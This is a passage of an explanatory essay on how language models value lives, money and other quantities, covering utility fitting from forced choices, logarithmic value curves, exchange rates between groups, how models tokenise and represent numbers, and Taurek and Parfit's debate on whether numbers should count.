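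Most of the information about distance comes from pairs where the model sometimes chooses one outcome and sometimes the other. If a model chooses x over y every time, the gap between them must be large, but it could be 4 or 40. The program has to place such outcomes by comparing both with others that lie between them. The experiments on lives therefore also included sums of money as reference points, although the models ranked nearly all of these sums below the lives.

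The number of queries needed to compare every pair grows quickly with the number of outcomes. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) compared every pair of 144 scenarios, which took 102,960 queries at ten per pair. With 500 outcomes there are almost 125,000 pairs, which would take about 1.25 million queries. Mazeika and colleagues instead began with randomly selected pairs, fitted a first set of utilities, and then chose new pairs of outcomes that had similar utilities and had appeared in few comparisons. They repeated this several times.

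The resulting utilities predicted choices that the program hadn't used in the fitting, more accurately for more capable models. The largest models also rarely had circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues then trained probes, simple regressions on a model's internal activations, to predict an outcome's utility from the text of that outcome alone. In larger models, the probes were nearly as accurate as the direct fit. This is some evidence that the model represents a ranking internally and doesn't merely produce one when asked to compare.

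### Fitting the logarithmic curve

So far, nothing in the procedure assumes that more of a good thing is better. The program treats "10 people saved" and "1,000 people saved" as two unrelated outcomes and gives each its own mean. Only afterwards did Mazeika and colleagues fit a curve through the means for each good:

U(N) = a ln N + b

The intercept b is the utility of a single unit, since ln 1 = 0. Because the slope is a, each doubling of the quantity adds 0.69a to the utility and each tenfold rise adds 2.3a, whatever the starting point. The fitted means should therefore lie along a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic horizontal axis.

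In an appendix, Mazeika and colleagues show this flattening for GPT-4o, using outcomes that give different individuals different amounts of wellbeing, measured in quality-adjusted life years (one unit is a year in full health). The means lie very close to the fitted logarithmic curves. This is stronger evidence than if the procedure had assumed a logarithm from the start, because the separate means could have followed any shape.

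The two-stage method can also misorder outcomes, because each mean contains some error. People who reran the released code sometimes found a larger sum of money ranked below a smaller one, such as $800,000 below $600,000, though a model asked directly about those two sums would almost certainly take the larger. The misordering probably comes from sampling only some of the pairs, and comparing all of them reportedly removes most such cases. Still, a misplaced outcome also shifts the estimates for the outcomes compared with it. Building the logarithmic curve into the first stage, or at least requiring that more of a good never ranks lower, would reduce the noise. But building in the curve would make it impossible to discover that it has another shape.

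Mazeika and colleagues excluded a good from the analysis when the mean squared error of its logarithmic fit was above 0.05. This is sensible when calculating exchange rates, which would mean little if the curve were wrong, but it also limits the published comparisons to goods that follow a logarithm. The paper describes the fit as "often" very good, but without the number of exclusions, readers can't tell how general the pattern is.

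The cut-off is also less strict than it sounds. An error of 0.05 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.22 on a scale where the utilities run from roughly −3 to 3. If a good's utility rises by 2 as the quantity grows from 1 to 1,000, the slope is about 0.29, and a miss of 0.22 is equivalent to misjudging the quantity by a factor of about two. If a model ignored the quantity completely, its utilities would lie on a flat line, which the formula fits perfectly with a = 0, so a good fit doesn't guarantee that the model responds much to the stakes.

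The logarithmic fit also doesn't rule out other curves that flatten. When the same team studied how models value delayed payments, they compared two formulas, and one clearly fitted GPT-4o better. For quantities, they report only the logarithm, although a power curve with a small exponent might fit about as well.

### Exchange rates between goods

With a curve for each good, we can calculate how much of one equals a given amount of another. N units of X and M units of Y are worth the same when their utilities are equal:

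a_X ln N + b_X = a_Y ln M + b_Y

Solving for M gives:

M = e^[(b_X − b_Y)/a_Y] × N^(a_X/a_Y)

If the slopes are equal, the exponent on N is 1 and the exchange rate M/N is e^[(b_X − b_Y)/a] at every quantity. If X's slope is 1.0, Y's is 0.8, and the intercepts are equal, the formula becomes M = N^1.25, so the exchange rate rises with N.

| Units of X | Units of Y with the same utility | Units of Y per unit of X |
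|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 18 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 316 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 5,600 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 |

Someone who tested single units would conclude that the model values the two goods equally, and someone who tested thousands would report a strong bias. Both would be right about the quantities they tested, so a quoted rate is incomplete without either a quantity or evidence that the slopes are equal.

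The exchange rate also depends on which good the calculation starts from. It is 5.6 units of Y per unit of X when starting from 1,000 units of X, but only 4 when starting from 1,000 units of Y, which match 251 units of X. Mazeika and colleagues combine forward and backward comparisons so that the rate from X to Y is always the reciprocal of the rate from Y to X. This lets them compare every good with a single reference good, but when the slopes differ, the combined figure mixes rates at different quantities.

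In its best-known result, "Utility Engineering" reports that GPT-4o valued one life in Japan as much as about 10 in the United States. This ratio comes from the two countries' fitted curves, so the model didn't have to choose directly between one Japanese patient and ten American ones. If the two curves have equal slopes, changing the country from the United States to Japan raised the utility as much as saving ten times as many people.

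The same exchange rate can reflect a strong or weak preference, depending on the slope. Suppose both spreads are 1. With a slope of 1, a rate of 10 to 1 implies a utility gap of 2.3, and the model would choose the Japanese patients about 95 per cent of the time when the numbers of patients are equal. With a slope of 0.1, the same rate implies a gap of only 0.23, and the model would choose them about 56 per cent of the time.

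Scope insensitivity can therefore make exchange rates look extreme. If a model hardly responds to the number of people, only a huge increase in that number will offset even a slight preference for one country. The rate correctly describes the fitted curves, but a reader who sees "10 to 1" will probably imagine a strong bias, when the cause might be a weak preference combined with a very flat curve. Publishing the slope next to each rate would let readers tell the two cases apart.

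### What a logarithmic value would mean

Taken literally, a logarithmic value curve means that going from 1 life saved to 10 adds as much value as going from 100,000 to 1,000,000, although the first step saves 9 more people and the second saves 900,000 more. If the value of saving N lives is a ln N, one further life adds roughly a/N, so after 100,000 lives have been saved, the next adds only about a/100,000.

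A chooser with this curve would still prefer the larger number whenever two options differ only in the number saved, but the curve affects how it divides resources. Suppose a health agency can expand one programme to save 10 people instead of 1, or another to save 900,000 instead of 100,000. If the agency adds the logarithmic values of the two programmes, the first expansion is worth 2.30a and the second 2.20a, so it would choose to save nine more people rather than 800,000 more.

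Most people would call this an error, whatever their wider moral views. A patient's life doesn't matter less to her because the same programme has already saved many strangers. A defensible way of valuing lives also shouldn't depend so heavily on where someone draws a programme's boundaries. If the agency split the large programme into thousands of local ones, each would start from a small number, and the same expansion would be worth far more.

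The first few lives could reasonably count for more in some cases. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) used outcomes such as saving 60 giant pandas from dying. If the aim is to preserve a species, the first breeding group matters much more than the same number of animals added to a large population. The same might be true of the last speakers of a language. But the extra value comes from the survival of the species or language rather than from the individual lives, and it wouldn't justify a logarithmic curve for patients from a country of 300 million people.

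Extra money adds less to a person's wellbeing the more they already have, because people spend on their most urgent needs first. An extra $1,000 may keep a poor family in its home, while a millionaire might not notice it. Economists often represent this with a logarithm, so that doubling an income adds the same amount of wellbeing at any level. On that assumption, going from $20,000 to $40,000 a year adds as much wellbeing as going from $200,000 to $400,000.

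The usual argument for a flattening value curve applies to a person's total wealth or income, not to the size of a single prize. For someone with $50,000, winning $20 is worth almost exactly twice as much as winning $10, because both prizes are tiny compared with what she already has. A logarithm of the prize alone would make the first $10 far more valuable than the second. The argument also doesn't apply to money that the recipient will spend on others. A charity that can treat one patient for every $1,000 should value its second million about as much as its first, as long as there are patients left to treat.

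The GPT-4o curves in the appendix describe years of good health for one individual, a case somewhere between money and lives. Some people would accept that a tenth extra year adds less to a life than the first. The best-illustrated logarithmic fit is therefore for a good where a flattening curve is fairly easy to defend, much easier than it would be for the number of people saved.

### Whether to take the logarithm literally

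We need some reason to think that the differences between a model's utilities represent amounts of value before we conclude that it undervalues the 100,001st life. A simple preference for more lives isn't enough, because it fits any rising curve, whether or not the curve flattens. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge this general point when they describe utility as unique only up to transformations that preserve the order.

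The Thurstonian fit places two outcomes close together if the model often switches between them, and far apart if it rarely does. With a logarithmic curve and equal spreads, the chance of choosing N units over M depends only on the ratio N/M, which is the pattern Weber's law describes. A model that can't tell large numbers apart precisely might therefore produce the same curve, whatever it values.

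The zero point is also arbitrary, because adding 5 to every mean utility leaves every choice probability unchanged. We therefore can't say that one outcome has twice the utility of another or calculate an elasticity from U(N). The slope a isn't directly comparable with the magnitude exponents researchers obtain from ratings.

There is another way to read the same numbers, which makes the curve look far less flat. In the Bradley–Terry model, a close relative of the Thurstonian one, each outcome has a positive worth w, and the probability of choosing x over y is w(x) / [w(x) + w(y)]. The program estimates the logarithm of the worth, so the worth itself is the exponential of the fitted value. *UtilityBench* (2026), a method for scoring models when some errors cost more than others, uses this to turn fitted values into costs. Equal differences between fitted values then become equal ratios between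 costs. Applied to the logarithmic curve, the same step gives:

w(N) = e^(a ln N + b) = e^b × N^a

This is a power curve with a as its magnitude exponent. If a is 1, worth rises in proportion to the number of lives, even though the fitted value rises only with the logarithm. We would therefore expect a straight line on a logarithmic axis from a model that values lives proportionally and chooses with this kind of randomness. The conversion is approximate for a Thurstonian fit, which assumes slightly different noise.

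Both readings predict the same choices between sure outcomes and the same exchange rates, so more of those forced choices can't distinguish them, but gambles can. Suppose a model faces an even chance of saving either 1 person or 1,000,000. If it maximises average logarithmic utility, the gamble is worth the same as saving 1,000 people for certain. If its value is proportional to the number of people saved, the gamble is worth the same as saving about 500,000 for certain. Even a rough experiment could detect a difference this large.

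Mazeika and colleagues tested gambles, mainly to see whether models follow the rules of expected utility. They compared each gamble's fitted utility with the average utility of its possible results, and the two were closer in more capable models. This is the best argument for reading the curve literally, since it suggests that the distances between utilities also govern how models handle risk. But the error they report is an average over many kinds of outcome, and their example offers an even chance of $100 or nothing. The logarithmic curve has no value at zero, because ln N falls to minus infinity there, so without some change to the formula it can't describe that gamble or one that might save no one.

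The later experiments by Marks and Vollberg fit poorly with the literal claim that utility follows the logarithm of the amount in the prompt, at least for small sums. A chooser that valued prizes of up to £12 by their logarithm would turn down many of the favourable gambles that most of the chat models they tested took. A defender could reply that the models treat small prizes as additions to someone's existing wealth, which would make the curve almost straight over that range. That reply is plausible, but it abandons the literal claim.

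### Tests on newer models

The forced-choice procedure itself has held up well. In June 2026, Zhou and Ackerman repeated it with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes involved people of different religions, people from different countries, animal species and political policies. All except the policies stated how many people or animals would be saved. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices not used to fit them, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and topic. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models of the time because of the cost.

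High accuracy shows that a model ranks outcomes consistently, but it doesn't show that the value curve is logarithmic. Zhou and Ackerman measure how often the fitted utilities identify the outcome the model prefers, so any curve that puts the outcomes in the same order would score equally well. Numbers may also make the model's choices easier to predict. If one option saves 1,000 people and the other saves 60, the larger number will often predict the choice without any information about religion or nationality. Average accuracy was highest for the religious outcomes, at 98.6 per cent, and lowest for the policies, at 92.1 per cent.

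Exchange rates have proved less stable than rankings. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4, on 50 outcomes. When the models made their choices as part of different writing tasks, the broad order across categories stayed the same, but the exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47.

The logarithmic formula helps explain how both can be true. The rate is an exponential of the gap in utility between two goods, so small changes in utility produce large changes in the number of lives. With equal slopes, the gap has to change by only 0.9a to shift the rate by a factor of 2.47. At a slope of 0.29, that is about 0.26 on a scale roughly six units wide, too little to change the ranking of very different outcomes.

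An informal rerun in late 2025 also found large differences between models. Grok 4 Fast valued lives almost equally across race and sex, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had some exchange rates above 10 to 1. The rerun used much the same method, so it also assumed that a logarithm describes every group. Researchers would need to compare the slopes as well as the rates to tell whether the differences reflect stronger preferences or flatter curves.

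## The view that models handle large numbers badly

On this view, the problem starts with how the model processes the numbers in the question. If it represents 1,000 deaths and 1,000,000 deaths as roughly the same amount, it will give both similar ratings and budgets, whatever it values.

A model could misread a number, for example by losing a digit or overlooking the word "million". It could also read the number correctly but store it on a compressed scale, where 10 and 100 are as far apart as 100,000 and 1,000,000. Misreading should make answers erratic, with occasional errors of a factor of ten or more, while compression should make them change smoothly but by less and less as the numbers grow.

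### How a numeral reaches the model

Before a model processes a prompt, a program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list. A common word is usually one token, but *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes how the treatment of numerals varies between developers. GPT-3's list was built from frequent strings of text, so it could include 710 but not 711. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a token for every string of up to three digits, and their tokeniser splits longer numerals into groups of three, starting from the left. The first two generations of Llama use a separate token for each digit.

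The table shows roughly what GPT-4 receives when a prompt mentions one million, leaving out spaces.

| Written form | Tokens |
|---|---|
| 1000000 | 100 · 000 · 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 · , · 000 · , · 000 |
| one million | one · million |
| 1 × 10^6 | 1 · × · 10 · ^ · 6 |

Without commas, the first token is "100", and the model has to use the number of remaining digits to distinguish a hundred thousand from a hundred million. Commas make the groups line up with thousands and millions. When the number is written with a word or an exponent, its size depends almost entirely on one token, so replacing "million" with "billion", or an exponent of 6 with 9, multiplies the stakes by a thousand.

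Singh and Strouse measured the effect of the digit grouping by having models add seven- to nine-digit numbers. Adding commas to the numbers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6 to 97.8 per cent and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9 per cent. Other separators, such as the hash sign, worked about as well, so the improvement probably came from the grouping and not from the familiarity of commas.

The tokeniser caused errors in GPT-3.5's addition, but they were almost always small. The model did worst when the numbers had no commas and the sum had more digits than either number being added. It got only about 8 per cent of these sums right. Its wrong answers almost always had the right number of digits and went wrong only from the fourth digit, which put them less than 1 per cent away from the correct answer.

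Those models date from March 2023, and the effect was weaker in the larger ones. But tokenisers still split numbers differently. According to *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026), GPT-4o receives the digits of 922,436.38 in groups, while Gemini 2.5 Pro receives them one by one.

### Size, digits and repeating patterns

Each layer of a language model recalculates the activations for every token. Researchers have trained probes on these activations to find out how they encode numbers, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

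Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave Llama 2 and Mistral 7B addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits. Their probes tracked the size of these numbers closely, although fewer than half of the estimates came within 1 per cent of the true value. The probes predicted the logarithm of each number, so "linearly" in the title means that the activations form a straight line against the number of doublings, not against the number itself.

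In Llama 2's first layer, the estimates clustered by the number of digits. The digit count is a rough logarithm, because each extra digit means about a tenfold increase. Later layers refined the estimates.

Levy and Geva (2024) argue in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that models store each digit separately. They trained probes that place a digit on a circle with ten positions. For numbers up to 2,000, these probes recovered every digit about 91 per cent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B. A similar probe for the whole number at once succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time.

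The mistakes models make when adding numbers fit this account. When the correct sum is 833, a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834, as if it got one digit wrong. About 80 per cent of Llama 3 8B's errors affected a single digit, often not the last one. But when Levy and Geva altered one digit in the activations, the model produced exactly the intended number only 10 to 15 per cent of the time and came close about half the time, so it probably also holds other information about the number.

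A model can represent both a number's digits and its rough size, much as a person reading 7,312 sees the digits and also knows that the number is about seven thousand. Misreading a digit could turn 900 deaths into 400, which would make the model's answers vary more. But it would rarely change the number of digits, so it can't easily lead the model to mistake 1,000 deaths for a million.

Newer models also encode numbers in repeating patterns. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in many systems, including GPT-OSS, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3. These patterns can distinguish 7 from 8 but not 7 from 1,007, so they carry little information about size.

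Fu and colleagues also found that a pattern isn't necessarily usable. An older type of network, the LSTM, had a stronger pattern of tens than a transformer (the design behind most chatbots) trained on the same text. But a probe could read a number's last digit from the transformer, while it did no better than chance on the LSTM. Other tidy arrangements of numbers inside a model may not be usable either.

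### When probes do better than answers

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found a large gap between what models' activations contain and what the models answer. They gave each of seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable values inside a network) one worked example, then asked which of two numbers was larger, such as 5.7 × 10² or 580. One number in each pair was in scientific notation. For the same pairs, a probe predicted the larger number from the activations at the end of the question.

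The table gives the percentage correct. The last two columns show the models' answers after fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task.

| Model | Model's answer | Probe | Answer after fine-tuning | Answer after fine-tuning with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
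| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 57.8 | 95.6 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 64.2 | 97.4 | 84.1 | 95.2 |

Several models scored little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, although a probe could find the answer in their activations. GPT-4.1, a much more capable model that answers without a separate reasoning stage, scored 94 per cent. Yuchi and colleagues had no access to its activations. They report in a footnote, without showing the data, that models compare two numbers in the same notation with 100 per cent accuracy.

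Some of the failures had little to do with numbers. Llama 2 always chose whichever position held the correct answer in the worked example, and it switched positions when Yuchi and colleagues swapped the example's two numbers. Giving the models up to five examples helped all of them. Even then, the small models stayed near chance when the two numbers differed by less than about 7 per cent, while GPT-4.1 and its smaller version got 75 to 85 per cent of these pairs right.

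The comparison also favours the probes, which were trained on 8,000 pairs while the models were given one example. After fine-tuning on the same 8,000 pairs, the models' average accuracy rose from 57.3 to 91.6 per cent. Most of the original gap therefore came from the difference in training. The activations already contained the information, but the models needed training to use it.

Yuchi and colleagues then changed the fine-tuning to also reward activations from which a probe could read the answer. This raised the average to 94.8 per cent, a gain of 3.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning (the abstract wrongly describes it as a gain over the base models). Mistral improved a good deal, but Llama 3.1 got slightly worse. The average gain is modest evidence that a clearer internal comparison leads to better answers.

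Notation affected the probes too. A probe trained on both notations estimated size very accurately, but one trained only on ordinary numerals explained 56 per cent of the variation in the size of numbers written in scientific notation. A probe trained only on scientific notation explained 34 per cent of the variation for ordinary numerals. Activations therefore seem to encode size somewhat differently in the two notations, so a prompt that moves from 900,000 to 10^6 may change how the model represents size as well as the amount.

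### Weber's law and the frequency of numbers

In its usual form, Weber's law makes the smallest noticeable difference, ΔN, a fixed share of the amount N:

ΔN / N = k

The constant k is the Weber fraction. If it is 0.2, a person can just tell 10 from 12, and 1,000 from 1,200.

Models might store numbers on a logarithmic scale because small numbers are so common in text. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, counted about 6 million whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 on web pages. The frequency of a number n was roughly proportional to n^−0.77, so a number ten times as large appeared about a sixth as often. This exponent describes the text and is not the magnitude exponent of any response.

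A theory from neuroscience called efficient coding connects frequency to spacing. It holds that a system with limited capacity should keep most of its precision for the inputs it meets most often. In the simplest version, the gap between neighbouring numbers on the internal scale f(n) is proportional to their frequency:

f′(n) ∝ n^−α

If α is exactly 1, f(n) is the logarithm of n, and every tenfold step has the same width. If α is 0.77, f(n) grows as n^0.23, and each tenfold step is about 1.7 times as wide as the one before. On a linear scale, each would be ten times as wide. The frequencies in text therefore predict strong compression, though slightly less than a logarithm would give.

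Cacioli tested this by putting 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into short sentences and measuring how far apart their activations were. In every layer of the main analysis, which covered the second half of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the distances matched differences between the numbers' logarithms better than differences between the numbers. In Llama's clearest layers, a logarithmic scale explained 83 to 88 per cent of the variation and a linear scale explained 14 to 32 per cent. The fitted exponent was about 0.01, so the compression was stronger than the simple theory predicts. Cacioli didn't train models on text with different number frequencies, so number frequency is a plausible but unproven cause.

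*Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) gives more mixed evidence. It looks for the direction along which a model's activations for different numbers vary most, and compares the widths of successive tenfold steps along it. In the six models, each step was between 0.54 and 1.33 times as wide as the last, which is close to a logarithmic scale or even more compressed.

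But in Llama 3.1 8B, the numbers were barely in order along this direction. In two other models, random strings of letters were also well ordered by length, so part of the pattern may come from longer numerals rather than larger amounts. Cacioli tried to separate the two effects and found that the size of the number explained 55 to 63 per cent of the variation in distances, while the number of digits explained 8 to 15 per cent.

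AlQuabeh and colleagues also used a method that is given the true numbers and finds the direction that best matches them. They conclude that this method hides the compression. Yet in five of the six models, each step was still less than five times as wide as the last, whereas on a linear scale it would be ten times as wide. Only Mistral 7B looked roughly linear, and its estimate was very uncertain. The "linear" and "logarithmic" findings therefore disagree less than the papers' titles suggest.

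### From internal spacing to answers

A logarithmic scale inside a model doesn't guarantee human-like judgements. Cacioli asked the models to compare amounts written in different forms, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama was right 75 per cent of the time when the amounts differed by 5 per cent, and 89 per cent when one was three times the other. Its estimated Weber fraction was 0.20, within the usual human range of 0.10 to 0.25, though the uncertainty ran from 0.04 to 0.36.

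Mistral had a similar internal scale, but its accuracy depended more on the absolute difference than on the ratio, and its Weber fraction was 0.53. A Qwen model that Cacioli added later behaved more like Llama.

When both numbers were in plain digits, Llama and Qwen chose correctly 99.9 per cent of the time. Mistral scored 50 per cent because it favoured one of the two answer letters. Cacioli takes this as a sign that Mistral can't reliably use its knowledge of size to compare numbers, but the answer format is a more likely cause, because Mistral scored 99.4 per cent on a different set of prompts with plain numerals.

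To find out which layers affect the answers, Cacioli shifted activations along the direction that tracks size. In Llama's layer 5, where the logarithmic pattern was fairly weak, this changed the probability of an answer by about 3 percentage points, four times as much as shifts in random directions. In layer 23, where the pattern was clearest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of a random shift.

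So the layers with the neatest scale were not the ones that most affected Llama's comparisons. The contrast was much weaker in Mistral, where the effects were 2.9 and 2.3 times the random effect. Later layers might also use size in a way that a shift along one direction can't reveal.

### Units and factors of ten

Changes of unit can cause much larger errors than slight imprecision about numbers. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) tested five open-weight systems on short word problems that stated the same quantities in different forms. In the standard form, the systems got 97 to 99.6 per cent right. When the problems used smaller units, such as 200 cm instead of 2 m, Mistral Small 4 fell from 98 to 70 per cent and gave 265 answers that were wrong by an exact power of ten. The three Qwen 3.5 systems lost no accuracy from the change of unit, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B lost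 less than 3 percentage points.

The ranking changed with scientific notation. Scores for the two versions of Qwen 3.5 9B fell by about 10 and 11 points, though some of their answers may have hit a length limit, and Mistral's score did not fall. Number words made almost no difference to any system, but Atta-Duncan tested only "two" to "twelve", so the result is little evidence about "one million".

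Scientific notation looked far worse in the first round of marking because the program couldn't read answers such as 8.23 × 10³. Research on scope neglect has the same weakness. If a model recommends "$3 million" and the experimenter's program records 3, a proportional response will look flat or erratic.

Models may also compare quantities without fully converting them to a common unit. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer. The models were accurate when the lengths were far apart and much less accurate when they were close.

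Two crude cues, which numeral is larger and which unit is larger, explained 82 per cent of the variation in one Qwen3 model's preferences, while the true difference in length explained 69 per cent. When the lengths were nearly equal, the cues explained 76 per cent and the true difference explained 2 per cent.

Sasaki and colleagues didn't test whether models treat "million" and "billion" like units. If models do, they might struggle to compare 900 million with 1.2 billion, but not 900 with 1.2 billion. A series of stakes that runs from 500 to 50,000 to 5 million could also cause trouble, because the numeral drops from 50,000 to 5 at the last step. Experimenters can avoid this by writing every amount in the same notation.

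More capable models seem less prone to such mistakes, although the evidence is thin. When *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) planted unit errors in a chain of reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large were largely unaffected, while GPT-4o-mini carried the error through to its final answer. *KohakuRAG* (2026), which describes a system that answers questions from documents, reports a case where a model gave 5,439 litres of water instead of 5,439,000. It attributes the error to confusion between "million liters" and "liters", though that would normally put the figure off by a factor of a million, not a thousand. In a set of recommended budgets, an error like this would appear as a sudden drop rather than a gradual flattening.

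### Whether this explains flat responses

Flat responses also occur with small numbers, such as percentages of a workforce, donations to eight victims and feelings about prizes of no more than £12. A model can therefore produce a flat curve without having trouble with large numbers.

A model would also have to misread numbers severely for misreading alone to flatten its responses. If a model values lives in strict proportion to their number but its ratings have a magnitude exponent of 0.2, it must be treating a thousandfold increase as a fourfold one, since 1,000^0.2 is about 4. Measured errors are far smaller. The probes of Yuchi and colleagues recovered numbers with a typical error of 2.3 per cent in simple prompts and 19 per cent in scientific papers, where numbers play many more roles.

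Models' near-perfect accuracy in comparing numbers written in the same notation supports the same conclusion. The reported 100 per cent is probably slightly too high, because Levy and Geva found that Llama 3 8B was right only 92 to 97 per cent of the time when two numbers under 1,000 differed by a single digit. But those pairs included numbers as close as 121 and 122, and a model that can usually tell those apart has not confused 10 deaths with 10,000.

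These tests leave some doubt about very large stakes. Yuchi and colleagues used numbers of up to 9 digits and found that the models' answers generally became less accurate as the numbers grew. Cacioli tested numbers only up to 1,000. Neither study compared "one million" with "1,000,000", and both tested mostly small models.

Comparison is also easier than rating. A model comparing two numbers only has to put them in order, but a model rating one disaster at a time has to weigh a number without a reference point. It could read "10,000 deaths" correctly and still give the number little weight.

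Compression remains a possible cause of flat ratings, because it doesn't require any misreading. Suppose a quick rating comes straight from a number's position on a logarithmic scale:

R = a + b log₁₀ N

If a is 20 and b is 5, the model rates 10 deaths at 25 and 1,000,000 deaths at 50. The average elasticity over that range is only 0.06, although the model has read both numbers correctly.

Models with compressed number scales can still add numbers, and some chat models rated sums of money almost in proportion to their size when all the sums appeared in one list. Compression would therefore be, at most, a default for quick judgements that a different prompt can override.

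When Zhu and colleagues pushed Mistral 7B's activations towards larger numbers, the model gave a larger sum up to 73 per cent of the time. This shows that activations related to size can affect arithmetic. Cacioli showed a smaller effect on comparisons. Neither experiment asked for a rating, a price or a choice between outcomes, so we would need separate evidence to show that the same activations determine how severe a model judges a disaster to be.

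The compression account also does not easily explain differences between models. Cacioli found almost the same exponent, about 0.01, in the internal scales of all three chat models. Yet the chat models in Marks and Vollberg's study differed greatly in how steeply their ratings rose. If those models also share one logarithmic scale, something else must explain why their ratings differed.

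## The view that some stakes should not change the answer

A model could read every number correctly, value each life equally and still give the same answer for ten deaths as for ten thousand, because the right answer is the same. The right answer might stay the same because the payer has no more money to spend, because further spending would do little good however many people are in danger, or because a moral rule forbids the only action that would save them.

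### Limits on useful spending

Suppose a relief agency has a budget B and needs k dollars per victim. Its spending S on N victims is then:

S = min(kN, B)

With a budget of $1 million and a cost of $100 per victim, spending rises in proportion to the number of victims up to 10,000, then stays flat. An experimenter who tested only 20,000 and 2 million victims would find the same spending for both. To check for such a limit, the experimenter can double the budget, which should double the level at which spending flattens. A budget limit could in principle explain the flat company spending of gpt-3.5-turbo.

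Extra money can also achieve less and less. Repairing a dam costs the same whether 1,000 or 100,000 people live downstream, and once the dam is safe, more money saves nobody. In less extreme cases, each further dollar prevents some deaths, but fewer than the one before. Suppose spending S prevents a share 1 − e^(−S/c) of N deaths, where c sets how quickly the returns fall, and the payer values each life at v. The net benefit is vN(1 − e^(−S/c)) − S, which is greatest when:

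S = c ln(vN/c)

If c and v are both $1 million, the best budget is $2.3 million for 10 people, $6.9 million for 1,000 and $13.8 million for a million. This payer values lives in proportion to their number, yet only doubles the budget when the stakes grow from a thousand lives to a million. A logarithmic budget is therefore not evidence that a model places a logarithmic value on lives. But the result depends on the type of help. Spending on food for famine victims, for example, should still rise almost in proportion to their number.

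Prizes of 20p and £12 are too small for the falling value of extra money to justify similar happiness ratings. Budget limits and falling returns also can't justify ratings of a disaster's severity that stay the same as the disaster gets worse, because raters don't spend any money by giving a higher rating.

### Whether numbers count when choosing whom to save

Moral reasons for a flat answer are more controversial. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagines owning a life-saving drug that six people need. One needs the whole supply, while each of the other five needs only a fifth. Taurek rejects the view, held by most people, that the owner should save the five unless there is a special reason not to.

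Taurek first considers a variation in which the one person, David, owns the drug. He argues that David may keep it because David wrongs none of the five by valuing his own life more than theirs. If David may keep the drug for himself, another owner with no special obligations may give it to him, so that owner has no duty to save the five.

Taurek also rejects the idea that five deaths are simply worse than one. They are worse for the five, but David's death is worse for David, and nobody suffers a loss five times as great as his. In the same way, many people's minor headaches don't add up to anyone having a migraine. Taurek would save five equally valuable objects from a fire rather than a sixth, because the five together are worth more to him. But he cares about people because of what each of them stands to lose, and that doesn't increase when others die too. He would flip a coin to give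 everyone an equal chance, even if the choice were between saving fifty people and saving one. Sanders spells out the same reasoning for one person against ten billion.

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replies that David's permission to put his own life first doesn't extend to other people. David would lose his life by giving the drug away, but an owner who is a stranger to all six loses nothing either way. Parfit also argues that suffering can be added up. Fifty headaches in one person's life involve more suffering than one headache, even though the person never feels them all at once. If suffering can be summed within one life, it can also be summed across fifty lives. Saving the larger group therefore treats people equally: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

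Parfit allows for a narrower limit on when numbers matter. Someone could hold that we should spare one person agony rather than spare any number of people a minor pain, and still agree that a million deaths are worse than one. On this view, a model's response should stay the same however many headaches are weighed against the agony, but it should change as the number of deaths grows.

Taurek's conclusion has few followers even among deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Deontological Ethics* gives one reason, using a variation on the trolley problem, in which a bystander can switch a runaway trolley from one track to another. If five deaths are no worse than one, the bystander has no reason not to switch a trolley heading for one worker onto a track with five. *Don't Count on Taurek* adds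 that his view leads to inconsistent choices.

Many deontologists would save the larger group, while others would flip a coin or hold a weighted lottery. If the lottery is weighted by group size, the larger group's chance of being saved is N/(N + M), where N is its size and M is the size of the smaller group. Five people would have an 83 per cent chance against one, and fifty would have a 98 per cent chance. A language model would produce the same percentages if the value it assigned to each group were proportional to the group's size and its choices followed the Bradley–Terry model.

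A coin toss is easier to defend when the groups are nearly equal in size. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* accepts that numbers count, but argues that when the choice is between saving 1,000,000 people and saving 1,000,001, giving everyone an equal chance may matter more than saving one extra life.

### When saving people requires killing someone

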